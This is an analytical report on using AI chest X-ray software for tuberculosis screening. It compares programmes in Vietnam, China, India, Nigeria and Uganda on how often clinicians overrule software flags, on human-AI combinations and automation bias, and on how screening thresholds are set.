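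Old scars might seem to be a good reason to reject a flag. In Zhongmu, the software's specificity was only 44% among people who reported having had TB before, compared with 95% among everyone else. But active disease was so common in this group that the flags were more likely to be right. Of the 46 people with past TB whom the software flagged, 26 (57%) had active TB according to the panel, compared with 44 of the 222 others it flagged (20%). A radiologist who had heard that CAD does badly on old scars, and dismissed its flags for that reason, would have thrown away the best ones. (The panel may have mistaken some scars for active disease too, as it had only the X-rays to go on.)

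### A veto in Vietnam's district facilities

The Vietnamese study covers many more patients and followed them through to laboratory testing. *Computer-Aided Detection for Chest Radiography to Improve the Quality of Tuberculosis Diagnosis* (Innes, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) reports on 24,945 X-rays taken between April and December 2022 in district facilities in five provinces. The software was qXR version 3, with a threshold of 0.60. An on-site physician, who might be a radiologist or a general, TB or diabetes doctor, also read every image.

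The programme chose WHO's parallel arrangement, in which a flag from either the software or the reader is supposed to lead to a confirmatory test. But it let physicians decide whether to order an Xpert test, whatever the software's result.

| Who flagged the image | People | Valid Xpert results | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician and software | 1,545 | 1,337 | 387 (28.9%) |
| Physician only | 736 | 720 | 10 (1.4%) |
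| Software only | 2,105 | 0 | unknown |

The software flagged 3,650 people. More than half of them, 2,105, were flagged only by the software, and none of those 2,105 went for an Xpert test. The software and the physicians were supposed to work in parallel, but the physicians effectively had a veto and used it in these cases.

"Overruled" may be too strong a word for some of these cases. The physicians could see the software's result, but Innes and colleagues could not tell whether or when the physicians took it into account. Physicians may not have read some of the 2,105 flags, and they may have accepted some of the 1,545 shared flags only after seeing the score. The Zhongmu study recorded a first reading, which made it possible to distinguish these cases.

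Images that only the physicians flagged rarely led to a TB diagnosis. It took 72 tests to find each case among them, compared with between three and four when the software flagged the image too. The programme's records show these mistakes because the patients were tested, and physicians can learn from each negative result. When a physician wrongly vetoes a test, there is no result to reveal the mistake.

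Verification bias affects this comparison too, and it favours the physicians because they could veto testing. All 397 positive Xpert results came from people whom a physician had flagged, so the physicians' sensitivity was 100% on the programme's records. Qure.ai's software scored 96.0–98.5%, depending on the quarter, but Innes and colleagues call this "pseudo-sensitivity" because testing was not systematic. Neither figure includes cases that went untested because of a physician's veto. In Yichang, Jiang and colleagues could count 159 confirmed cases that the software flagged and radiologists didn't, but only because those people reached the national register by another route.

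### What the missing tests might have found

One way to estimate the harm from letting staff overrule the software is to look at a programme that didn't allow it. *Implementing a chest X-ray artificial intelligence tool to enhance tuberculosis screening* (Vijayan, Jondhale and colleagues, 2023) describes such a project in Nagpur, India, where local health practitioners sent slum residents with possible TB for free X-rays at eight private laboratories. Radiologists and the qXR software each read 8,303 images, and the radiologists couldn't see the software's results. The project advised anyone flagged by either to have a molecular sputum test.

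Of these people, 213 turned out to have TB, including 37 whom doctors diagnosed without laboratory proof. The radiologist and the software had both flagged 176 of them, the software alone 29 and the radiologist alone 8. If the radiologist had been able to veto the software's flags, 29 of the 213 cases, or 14%, would have been missed. The true number is probably higher, because only about half of the people flagged gave sputum. Vijayan and colleagues don't say how many people each reader flagged, so we can't tell how many tests it took to find those 29 cases. The team included staff of Qure.ai, which makes qXR.

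Letting even a good reader overrule the software can mean missing cases. A screening survey in rural South Africa, described in *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis*, sent everyone who had symptoms or scored above a low CAD threshold for sputum tests and found 99 people with TB. A radiologist who didn't know the scores read 19 of their X-rays as normal. This radiologist was better than the survey's software, an older version of CAD4TB, which had the same sensitivity but lower specificity. If the radiologist had been able to overrule the software, the survey could have missed up to 19 of these people, though any with symptoms would still have been tested.

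For the 2,105 untested people in Vietnam, three assumptions give a range of estimates:

- **Low.** TB was as rare among them as among the people whom only a physician flagged (10 in 720). This treats a software flag that a physician rejects as worth no more than a physician's flag that the software rejects.
- **Middle.** The software alone found as many cases, relative to those both found, as it did in Nagpur (29 for every 176).
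- **High.** TB was as common among them as among the people whom both flagged (387 in 1,337). The physicians' rejections would then have carried no information at all.

| Assumption | Missed cases | Vetoes that were correct | Tests needed per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29 | 99% | 72 |
| Middle | 64 | 97% | 33 |
| High | 609 | 71% | 3.5 |

The programme confirmed 397 cases. By overruling the software, physicians may have missed anywhere from one case for every 14 confirmed to more cases than the programme confirmed. Their sensitivity would then be 93%, 86% or 39%, depending on the estimate, rather than the apparent 100%. These figures exclude any cases that neither the physicians nor the software flagged.

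The low estimate favours the physicians, because it puts the risk of TB among people the software flagged at 1.4%, slightly below the 1.6% that the programme confirmed among everyone it X-rayed. The high estimate is also hard to believe, since even a poor reader's rejection usually lowers the odds of TB a little. The middle estimate, 64, could be too low or too high. The Nagpur radiologists were probably better readers than Vietnam's district physicians, which would make it too low. But Nagpur also used a lower threshold of 0.5, so its software had more chances to find cases on its own, which would make it too high.

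*Evaluating the Usefulness of Artificial Intelligence-based Chest X-Ray Screening* describes three public health facilities in Chhattisgarh, central India, that sent everyone flagged by qXR for sputum testing. Of the 363 people flagged, 162 (45%) had TB confirmed by a laboratory or diagnosed by a doctor. The population was mainly tribal and at high risk, and nobody recorded which flags a physician would have rejected, so the result doesn't fill the gap in the evidence from Vietnam.

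Newer publications haven't filled this gap either. *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding* (Vijayan, Nair and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Qure.ai employees, reviews how such programmes have fared and favours running the software on every chest X-ray a facility takes. It gives no figure for how often staff reject the software's flags.

Most vetoes were correct in all three scenarios for Vietnam, but that is little help in deciding whether physicians should have a veto. Under the low assumption, 99% of vetoes were correct, yet the blocked tests would have been as productive as the 720 that physicians ordered on their own suspicion. Under the other two assumptions, the blocked tests would have been a better use of the money than those 720.

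The programme also lost people when the physician and the software agreed. Both had flagged another 208 people who have no valid Xpert result. Some of them had "trace" results, faint positives that the study excluded because they are hard to interpret. If the rest had TB as often as the others whom both flagged, the programme may have lost several dozen cases among them.

### Did more agreement find more TB?

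Innes and colleagues report that agreement between the physicians and the software rose over the nine months, as did the number of confirmed cases per X-ray. They conclude that training improved agreement, and that greater agreement led to more TB being found. They also treat this as evidence that the software's flags were mostly sound. The quarterly figures give some support to the claim that training improved agreement, but are much weaker evidence that agreement led to more TB being found.

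| | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities taking part | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| X-rays | 5,826 | 9,696 | 9,423 |
| Physicians' flags that the software shared | 47% | 69% | 76% |
| Software's flags that physicians shared | 30% | 38% | 52% |
| X-rays that the software flagged | 12.9% | 14.1% | 16.3% |
| Software's flags that led to a valid Xpert result | 28% | 35% | 43% |
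| Positive results among those | 23% | 30% | 30% |
| Confirmed cases per 100,000 X-rays | 858 | 1,526 | 2,112 |

The share of physicians' flags that the software also flagged rose from 47% to 76%. Part of this rise came from physicians flagging fewer X-rays that the software had passed. These fell from 4.3% of all X-rays in the first quarter to 2.7% in the last, which saves tests but can't find more TB. The share of the software's flags that physicians accepted is a better measure of whether they were missing fewer cases, and it rose from 30% to 52%.

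Almost all the confirmed cases came from images that both the software and the physician flagged, and the yield from these images in the last quarter was about 2.5 times that in the first. Three increases multiply to produce this rise. The share of X-rays that the software flagged grew by a factor of 1.27, the share of its flags that led to a test result by a factor of 1.56, and the share of those results that were positive by a factor of 1.28. Only the second directly measures whether physicians followed the software more often. Without it, the yield would still have risen by about 60%.

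The software's threshold stayed the same throughout, and training physicians doesn't change its scores, so if it flagged more people, the most likely reason is that the patients had changed. Three more facilities joined between the first quarter and the last, and they may have had sicker patients, or physicians who already agreed with the software more. Innes and colleagues had no individual data on age or symptoms to check this. Part of the rise in positive results may have come from physicians getting better at choosing which flags to accept. But without a comparison group, it is impossible to separate the effect of better decisions from that of a different mix of patients. It is also unclear whether physicians who agreed more often had learned to read X-rays better or had simply begun to defer to the software.

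*An Effective Health System Approach to End TB* (Innes, Lebrun and colleagues, 2024) compared seven facilities that adopted the software with 23 in the same provinces that did not. At the seven, the yield rose from 3,538 people diagnosed per 100,000 X-rays in April–December 2021 to 4,645 in the same months of 2022. At the other 23, it was 2,357 in 2022. However, the seven had a higher yield before they got the software than the other 23 had a year later. The software was not assigned at random, and the paper gives no 2021 figure for the 23, so it is impossible to tell how much of the seven facilities' improvement would have happened anyway as Vietnam recovered from the pandemic.

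The two papers' totals also don't match. The later paper reports 3,352 Xpert tests from 19,289 X-rays at seven facilities with the software. The earlier paper reports only 2,061 valid results from 24,945 X-rays at up to eight facilities over the same months. The totals may differ because the papers included different patients and results, but neither paper reconciles them. Some people counted as untested in the earlier paper may therefore have been tested.

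### Reasons to reject a flag

Cao and colleagues think the Zhongmu radiologists rejected so many flags mainly because they had little confidence in the software. They attribute the cases the radiologists missed on their first reading to poor knowledge of what TB looks like on an X-ray, and recommend more training. The lack of confidence was understandable, since China had not approved any such software for clinical use at the time. By the panel's reading, about three in four of the software's flags were false alarms, so a radiologist who rechecked each flagged image with an open mind would usually have found no active TB.

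Distrust can also keep the software out of a clinic. In Nagpur, the local radiology association at first blocked more than 25 private X-ray laboratories from installing qXR. It relented after repeated meetings, but too late for those laboratories to take part. Distrust doesn't seem to dominate everywhere, though. Barrett, Creswell and colleagues (2022), in *User perspectives on the use of X-rays and computer-aided detection for TB*, surveyed people who ran TB projects, 19 of whom used CAD. Only three named interpreting the results as one of their main challenges, a category that covered both distrusting the software and treating its score as a diagnosis. But most respondents were managers and only four were clinicians, so their answers may not reflect the views of staff who read X-rays all day.

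In Vietnam, the way facilities divided up the work may have mattered as much as what staff thought of the software. One doctor, perhaps in a diabetes clinic, ordered the X-ray. Someone in radiology read it, and the TB unit might then order the Xpert test. These people often worked in separate places, so a flag could easily get lost between them without anyone deciding it was wrong. Innes and colleagues suspect that district physicians would have done better reading only the images the software had already flagged, but this sequence didn't fit how the facilities worked. It would also still have let physicians overrule the software.

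The physicians may also have had good reasons to overrule the software. Innes and colleagues note that it may have mistaken foreign objects lying over the lungs for disease, and that physicians would have been right to ignore those flags, but they don't say how often this happened. The programme also accepted patients as young as six, although WHO recommends CAD only for people aged 15 and over. And the physicians could consider a patient's symptoms and history, while the software had only the image.

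Tests and staff time may also have been short. At the seven facilities with the software, the number of people flagged rose from 1,322 to 3,884 between 2021 and 2022, and the share of them who got an Xpert test fell from nearly all to 86%. The national programme supplied the test cartridges, but staff still had to collect usable sputum and often send it elsewhere. A shortage would make it reasonable to test only the most suspicious cases, but it doesn't explain whom the physicians chose to test. Over a third of their tests went to people the software had not flagged, and those tests found only 10 cases.

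A physician who rejects a TB flag may also have recognized another disease. *If not TB, what could it be?*, an analysis of X-rays from Kenya's 2016 national TB survey, argues that recognizing other diseases still takes a human reader. But an image that looks like pneumonia to a physician can be TB. In Zhongmu, the local radiologists diagnosed pneumonia in 593 patients, and the panel agreed on only 126.

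The Kenyan survey also suggests that modest training doesn't by itself make staff reluctant to refer people. Such surveys encourage clinical officers to flag anything doubtful, and radiologists later judged half of the images the officers had reported as abnormal to be normal. The Zhongmu radiologists erred in the opposite direction, in ordinary clinics where nobody had asked them to search for TB. Some of the overruling in China and Vietnam may therefore reflect how staff understood their job, which a programme can change more quickly than their skill at reading X-rays.

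## Does a second look by a weaker reader add anything?

A weaker reader can improve a stronger reader's results if the two make different mistakes. A clinical officer who misses more tuberculosis cases than CAD, for example, may still catch some that CAD missed. Whether the officer's second look helps depends on how often the two miss the same patients and on what the programme does when they disagree.

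### Two readings of one image

Suppose a CAD product has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, a reader has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, and their errors are independent. The reader is then as likely to catch a case the software missed as one it caught. The reader is also as likely to wrongly flag a person without tuberculosis whom the software cleared as one whom it wrongly flagged.

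If the programme tests only people whom both the software and the reader flag, it finds 0.90 × 0.60 = 54% of TB cases. A person without TB gets a test only if both raise a false alarm, which happens 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of the time, so specificity is 99.5%. If the programme tests anyone whom either flags, it misses a case only when both miss it, which happens in 0.10 × 0.40 = 4% of cases, so sensitivity is 96%. Specificity falls to 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%.

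The disagreements help show whether either rule is worth having. The table covers 10,000 people, 2% of whom have TB.

| Who flags the image | People | With TB | Tests per case found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD and reader | 157 | 108 | 1.5 |
| CAD only | 1,003 | 72 | 14 |
| Reader only | 453 | 12 | 38 |
| Neither | 8,387 | 8 | about 1,050 |

The reader's opinion is informative. Of the people CAD flags, 69% have TB when the reader agrees with the flag and 7% when the reader rejects it. But 7% is still more than three times the rate in the whole group, flagged and unflagged. Giving the reader a veto would avoid 1,003 tests but send home 72 people with TB, or 40% of the cases the software had found.

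Finding one case among people whom only the reader flags takes 38 tests, more than among people whom the software flags but the reader would dismiss. A programme that can afford to test the first group can therefore afford to test the second. The physicians in Vietnam prioritised the first group instead.

The reader's 12 extra cases also took 10,000 readings to find. The programme could instead lower the software's threshold and give the same 453 tests to the people who scored just below the current one. A second reader is worth paying for only if they find more cases than lowering the threshold would.

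### When both miss the same cases

Assuming that the reader's errors are independent of the software's probably overstates what the reader adds, because faint lesions are hard for both to detect. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence of this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had 227 professional radiologists judge chest X-rays from 324 patients for conditions other than TB. Among images that an expert panel considered free of a condition, the radiologists tended to be more suspicious of those that an AI system also scored higher for that condition.

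In the extreme case, the reader finds only TB that the software also finds. Letting either one flag then adds no cases at all, though it still adds the reader's false alarms. At the opposite extreme, the reader happens to catch every case the software missed. With the same two accuracies as before, the programme's sensitivity would be:

| Cases the reader finds | Both must flag | Either may flag |
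|---|---|---|
| Only ones CAD also finds | 60% | 90% |
| Independent of CAD | 54% | 96% |
| All the ones CAD misses | 50% | 100% |

The reader who adds the most when working in parallel with the software also causes the most missed cases when given a veto. The cases they find overlap least with the software's, so they reject more of its correct flags.

Yichang is an example of the top row because the software there, at its maker's threshold, flagged every confirmed case that the radiologists found. Jiang and colleagues calculated that referring anyone flagged by either the software or the radiologists would have caught as many cases as the software alone, but with 41 more referrals and a radiologist reading all 93,319 images. Referring only people flagged by both would have caught only as many cases as the radiologists did alone.

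### Deciding with the software's answer in view

These rules combine two separate readings mechanically. In most clinics, a person sees the CAD result and then makes a single decision. That person could in principle do better than either rule by following the software on some images and their own judgement on others.

Rajpurkar, O’Connell and colleagues (2020), in *CheXaid*, tested this with 13 South African physicians who had six months to 25 years of experience diagnosing TB in people with HIV. All the patients had HIV and were in hospital in Cape Town with suspected TB, which laboratory tests confirmed in 41% of the test cases. For every patient, the physicians saw the X-ray and clinical data such as temperature, haemoglobin and white blood cell count. For some patients, they also saw the algorithm's rating of how likely TB was, on a five-step scale from very unlikely to very likely, with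 a visual explanation.

| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Physicians with the algorithm | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

Accuracy here is the share of all patients classified correctly. Calling every patient free of TB would have scored about 0.59, and the unaided physicians did hardly better. With the algorithm's help, they closed about a quarter of the gap between their accuracy and the algorithm's. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have distrusted the algorithm or been overconfident in their own diagnoses. The five-step scale may also have obscured the algorithm's confidence in borderline cases.

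But the algorithm's lead came from the clinical data, not from reading X-rays better. When Rajpurkar and colleagues trained a version without that data, its accuracy dropped to 0.61 and its AUC to 0.57. The physicians had the same data on the screen, but they lacked a good way of weighing it, which the algorithm had learned from 563 earlier patients.

The patients came from two earlier studies. When Rajpurkar and colleagues trained the algorithm on one study and tested it on the other, its accuracy fell to 0.67 in one direction and 0.60 in the reverse. Smaller training sets explain some of the drop, but a physician at another hospital might still have been right to distrust this algorithm.

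### What larger experiments found

The order in that table (person alone, then person with software, then software alone) is common. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, measured in standard deviations) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

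The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both the people and the AI when the people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One team's experiments show both patterns with the same set-up. The AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people and 69% for the two together. It was also right 73% of the time when identifying birds, but people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. In more than 95% of the systems they covered, a person made the final decision, as a reader with a veto does.

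Later evidence for this finding is mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2022–23 experiments alone showed no overall effect. But in *AutoAnalysis*, a much larger update that used AI agents to find and code the studies, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) again found that combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). That estimate rests on the 171 results, out of 1,955, for which researchers had also tested the AI alone. The update covers only generative AI, so it provides little direct evidence about CAD, but it shows that the pattern isn't limited to older systems. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The experiments varied enormously, and neither average predicts what would happen in a particular clinic.

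The radiologist experiment is closer to clinical practice. Agarwal and colleagues varied whether radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. They measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists. The AI, with an AUC of 0.85, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions brought the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

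The average was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI's predictions helped when they ruled out a condition with high confidence, and did harm when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure. Radiologists who were confident that nothing was wrong did worse on average with the predictions, which misled too many of those who had been right.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as if it were independent of what they had seen. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease and a faint shadow triples the odds, raising the chance from 10% to 25%. The AI gives a higher score because of the same shadow. A radiologist who treats the score as new evidence triples the odds again and arrives at 50%, although the score added no new information. In their model, radiologists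 who only give the AI too little weight still do better with its predictions than without them, but double counting can make them do worse.

Even someone who combined the two sources perfectly would have reached an AUC of only 0.88. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to a radiologist or the AI, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's answer. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reanalyses part of the same data, using a method that assigns each image to the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist with AI. When the radiologist's time was free, the method raised the score by about 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. As that time became more expensive, the method eventually gave every image to the AI. These were professional radiologists, so a clinical officer would presumably add less.

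### Too little trust and too much

People can waste a machine's advice by giving it too little weight. The radiologists did this, and so did the people in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), who stuck partly to their own first judgements even though the AI was often more accurate. The township radiologists in Zhongmu, who rejected most of the software's flags, may have done the same.

The opposite failure is automation bias, in which people rely too much on an automated result. The review *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In another experiment in the review, recruiters with a better AI assessed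 CVs less carefully than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one, and did worse. According to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), automation bias is most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. A screening day with 300 X-rays to read fits that description well.

A clinical officer who is less accurate than CAD can become exactly as accurate by accepting all of its results. The programme is then paying for a check it isn't getting, but no patient is worse off while the software works normally. Deference does harm when the software goes wrong in a way the officer could have noticed. Experiments that give people wrong advice show how bad the results can be when this happens, but not how often it does.

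Staff who can overrule the software and give it too little weight do harm even when it is working properly. Telling them to trust it more would mean fewer missed cases, but would also make them less likely to notice a fault. A programme can avoid some of this conflict by asking staff for something other than a second opinion on the same image.

### What staff know that isn't in the image

Clinic staff can ask patients about a cough. For *Comparing tuberculosis symptom screening to chest X-ray with artificial intelligence*, John, Abdulkarim and colleagues (2023) screened 5,297 people at camps in rural north-east Nigeria. They asked for sputum from anyone who had a symptom or a qXR score of at least 0.3, and Xpert found 85 people with TB. They then calculated how many of the 85 they would have found under other rules for choosing whom to test, and how many tests each rule would have required.

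| Who gets a test | Tests | Cases found | Extra tests per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.5 or more | 424 | 76 | |
| Score of 0.3 or more | 738 | 81 | 63 |
| Score of 0.5 or more, or a cough of at least two weeks | 682 | 83 | 37 |
| Score of 0.5 or more, or any cough | 829 | 85 | 45 |

Starting from a threshold of 0.5, the programme would have found more cases per test by asking about coughs, which takes no skill at reading X-rays, than by lowering the threshold to 0.3. The advantage isn't certain, because the difference comes down to a handful of patients and only 29% of people with symptoms gave sputum. The number of cases among people with low scores and no symptoms is also unknown, because the team didn't ask them for sputum.

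Symptoms mattered even more in a larger Nigerian programme. Alege, Useni and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the use of the ultra-portable digital x-ray with CAD4TB*, report on eight states where staff sent people for testing if they had symptoms or scored at least 50 on CAD4TB. Of 920 patients with confirmed TB that was not resistant to rifampicin, 438 had scored below 50, so testing by score alone would have missed nearly half of them. Alege and colleagues take this as a reason to recalibrate the threshold, and a lower one would no doubt have caught some of the 438.

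Staff can also see when something is wrong with an image. Okoye, Ilozumba and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing AI-enabled chest X-ray for community-based integrated screening for tuberculosis*, found that patterned clothing caused false positives early in a project in two other parts of Nigeria, until the team took steps to prevent them. In Vietnam, the suspected cause was foreign objects lying over the lungs. A radiographer who has never diagnosed TB can recognize a button or a blurred image, ask the patient to change and take the X-ray again. The software then scores the new image, so staff don't have to decide whether a shadow is TB.

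The strongest argument for a trained second reader is, in principle, that they can recognize other diseases. In *If not TB, what could it be?*, expert radiologists reviewed 1,123 of the images that clinical officers in Kenya's national survey had marked as abnormal. They saw an enlarged heart in 23.1% of them, active TB in 3.6% and signs of chronic obstructive lung disease in 3.2%. But in Okoye and colleagues' project, qXR itself flagged 2,367 people for possible heart or chronic lung disease. Only 285 of them reached the hospital, where doctors confirmed a diagnosis in 254, and three months later records showed just 23 still in care. Patients had to pay their own fares, and often for further tests. A second reader couldn't have given these people the affordable treatment they lacked.

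Finally, staff find out whether a patient can produce sputum. In Okoye's project, 213 of the 1,336 people the team wanted to test could not. People with advanced HIV often can't, and a clinician's judgement is hardest to replace when a test result is negative or missing.

The software could use some of this knowledge. CheXaid took haemoglobin and past TB as numerical inputs, and a tick-box for cough would be simpler. But someone has to ask about the cough and record the answer, which is a different job from rereading the X-ray.

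### Programmes that go straight from flag to test

Several large programmes have skipped a second reading before the sputum test. In Delhi, teams used Qure.ai software to X-ray 168,568 slum residents aged 15 and over between July 2025 and March 2026. According to The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026), the software flagged 18,377 people, of whom 16,866 (about 92%) completed a molecular test, and 877 had TB. In the Vietnamese programme, only 37% of the software's flags led to a valid Xpert result. Neither the Pioneer article nor *Accelerating an end to TB in urban India*, from The Union, one of the organizations behind the Delhi project, mentions anyone rereading the flagged images before staff asked for sputum.

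The Nigerian camps that John and colleagues describe had a radiographer but no one to read the X-rays. They had little choice, because one of the two states had two public-sector radiologists for more than 4.5 million people. The realistic alternative to unchecked software was screening by symptoms.

In Okoye and colleagues' project, radiologists reviewed images remotely, and only when someone with a suspicious X-ray had a negative Xpert result or couldn't give sputum. A reader at that stage can add a diagnosis but can't block a test. Radiologists' reviews and clinical assessments led to TB treatment for 199 people, nearly as many as the 204 people with Xpert-confirmed TB.

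| Programme | Reason for a test | Screened | Tested | Confirmed | Confirmed per 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi, 2025–26 | CAD flag | 168,568 | 16,866 | 877 | 5.2 |
| North-east Nigeria, 2022 (John and colleagues) | CAD flag or symptoms | 5,297 | 1,021 | 85 | 8.3 |
| Eight Nigerian states, 2022 (Alege and colleagues) | CAD flag or symptoms | 94,694 | 9,982 | 986 | 9.9 |
| Two Nigerian states, 2023–24 (Okoye and colleagues) | CAD flag or symptoms | 9,585 | 1,123 | 204 | 18.2 |

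The programmes can't fairly be ranked by the last column because they recruited people differently. The Delhi teams tried to X-ray every adult in the chosen slums, whereas John and colleagues advertised "lung health" camps, which attract people with lung problems. The programmes also used different products and thresholds, and only the Nigerian ones tested people on the basis of symptoms alone.

Differences in how common TB is could explain much of the gap on their own. In a population where 0.6% of people have TB, the CAD product from the start of this section, with 90% sensitivity and specificity, would flag 10.5% of people, and 5.2% of those flagged would have TB. Both figures are very close to Delhi's. If 2% of the population had TB, 16% of those flagged would have it. Other combinations of accuracy and prevalence would fit Delhi's figures equally well.

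As a rough estimate, a veto by the reader from the start of this section would have spared Delhi about 15,500 tests and missed about 350 of its 877 cases. This assumes that the reader checked the flags of the people who were tested and made errors independent of the software's. John and colleagues' estimate of what their camps could save implies a price of around $10 per test. At that price, the veto would have saved about $440 in tests for each person with TB who was sent home, not counting the reader's pay.

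Clinicians' judgement after the test also needs checking. In the eight-state programme, clinicians diagnosed TB in 1,466 people without laboratory proof, while tests confirmed it in 986. The balance varied widely between sites. Benue had 283 diagnoses without laboratory proof and 46 with it, while one of the two sites in Osun had 44 and 231. Some of these clinicians may have treated patients whose TB the test had missed, and some may have put people without TB on months of antibiotics. The programme's records don't show which cases were which.

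None of these programmes compared patients whose flags a reader could cancel with patients whose flags went straight to testing. The Union is running a randomized trial in three cities in Telangana, southern India, that will cover 250,000 people and should finish recruiting in mid-2028. It has announced comparisons of screening tools, such as AI-read X-rays and low-cost tests done near the patient, but not of whether a person may overrule the software.

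## Who sets the threshold, and what does that decide?

When CAD replaces the reader, the main human judgement left is the choice of threshold, which applies to everyone the programme screens. The threshold determines how many people with TB the programme misses and how many tests it uses. CAD can rank X-rays from least to most suspicious, but somebody has to decide how many tests are worth running to find one more case.

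### When is a test worth doing?

Let *p* be a person's chance of having TB. Let *B* be the benefit of testing someone who has it, which includes earlier treatment and fewer infections among the people around them, minus the price of the test. Let *C* be the cost of testing someone who doesn't have it, which includes the cartridge, staff time, a wasted trip and some worry. On average, testing does more good than harm if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. Rearranged, this gives a simple rule: refer the person if

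*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*).

If a programme thinks that finding one case justifies 49 fruitless tests, *B* is 49 times *C* and the cut-off is 1/50, or 2%. *C* is higher when the laboratory is already full, because testing one person delays someone else's test.

The rule depends on a person's chance of TB, which a CAD score doesn't give directly, so someone has to find out which score corresponds to a 2% chance among the people who will actually come. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, did this in Uganda, where they screened 52,835 people with version 3.2 of qXR. The score at which 2% of people would test positive was 0.47 for men under 40 and 0.89 for women aged 40 and over. With a single threshold of 0.65, the programme would test a woman of 50 who scored 0.7 and send home a man of 25 who scored 0.6, although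 he is more likely to have TB. Separate thresholds by age and sex fix this, but they raised estimated sensitivity only from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity.

The rule also concerns the person whose score is right at the threshold rather than the average person above it, whose chance of TB can be very different.

### Two thresholds for 10,000 people

*Can artificial intelligence (AI) be used to accurately detect tuberculosis (TB)* (Qin, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) evaluated five products in Bangladesh and reported results for qXR version 3 at two nearby thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.51 raised sensitivity from 90.2% to 92.6% and reduced specificity from 74.3% to 70.3%. The triage study used X-rays from 2014 to 2016 and appeared in a journal in 2021. Nearly all the patients had symptoms, and 15.3% had TB.

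Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 1% have TB. At a threshold of 0.60, the software flags about 90 of the 100 people with TB and about 2,540 (25.7%) of the 9,900 without it. The table shows results for both thresholds and for two from the newer Ugandan study.

| Data and threshold | Cases found | Cases missed | Tests | Tests per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, 0.60 | 90.2 | 9.8 | 2,635 | 29 |
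| Bangladesh, 0.51 | 92.6 | 7.4 | 3,033 | 33 |
| Uganda, 0.5 | 79.1 | 20.9 | 594 | 8 |
| Uganda, 0.1 | 89.9 | 10.1 | 1,714 | 19 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.51 finds about 2 more cases for about 400 more tests, or 166 tests for each extra case. The average rises only from 29 tests per case to 33, so a manager who watched only the average might underestimate how many tests each extra case takes. By the rule above, the lower threshold makes sense only if finding a case is worth at least 165 fruitless tests. At around $10 a test, the price implied by the Nigerian screening camps, each extra case would cost about $1,700 in tests.

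The Ugandan figures are better suited to screening. In Dhaka, most of the people without TB were ill with something else, and many had abnormal lungs. The Ugandan teams X-rayed thousands of healthy passers-by, whose clear images are easy to score correctly, so reaching about 90% sensitivity took far fewer tests in Uganda than in Dhaka. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 would find about 11 more cases for about 1,120 more tests, or roughly 104 tests per additional case.

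However, the Ugandan sensitivities depend on Sung and colleagues' assumption that 0.1% of participants who scored below 0.1 would have tested positive. These participants, 83% of the total, did not have to give sputum. If 0.3% of them would have tested positive, which is the researchers' estimate for the whole country, sensitivity at a threshold of 0.1 falls from 89.9% to 74.5%.

### Four ways to choose

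Stop TB Partnership describes four strategies in its guide for programme managers. They differ mainly in whose sputum the programme tests.

| Strategy | Who gives sputum | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full local study | Everyone in the study, whatever their score | A research team and a laboratory that can take many extra samples |
| Iterative calibration | Everyone in each sample, or only flagged people, depending on the target | Someone with specialist statistical training |
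| Reactive adjustment | Flagged people, and some others with signs of TB | A manager who reviews routine results |
| Set and forget | Flagged people | Nobody, once someone has picked the number |

The full local study follows a WHO toolkit. Each participant gets an X-ray, a CAD score and a laboratory test, and the team calculates sensitivity and specificity at every possible threshold. To measure a sensitivity *s* to within five percentage points, the team needs 1.96² × *s*(1 − *s*) / 0.05² people with TB. For an expected sensitivity of 90%, that is 138 people. Finding them means testing 920 people at a triage clinic where 15% have TB, 6,900 where 2% have it, and 27,600 where 0.5% have it. WHO warns that the study may become too expensive where fewer than about 1% of people have TB.

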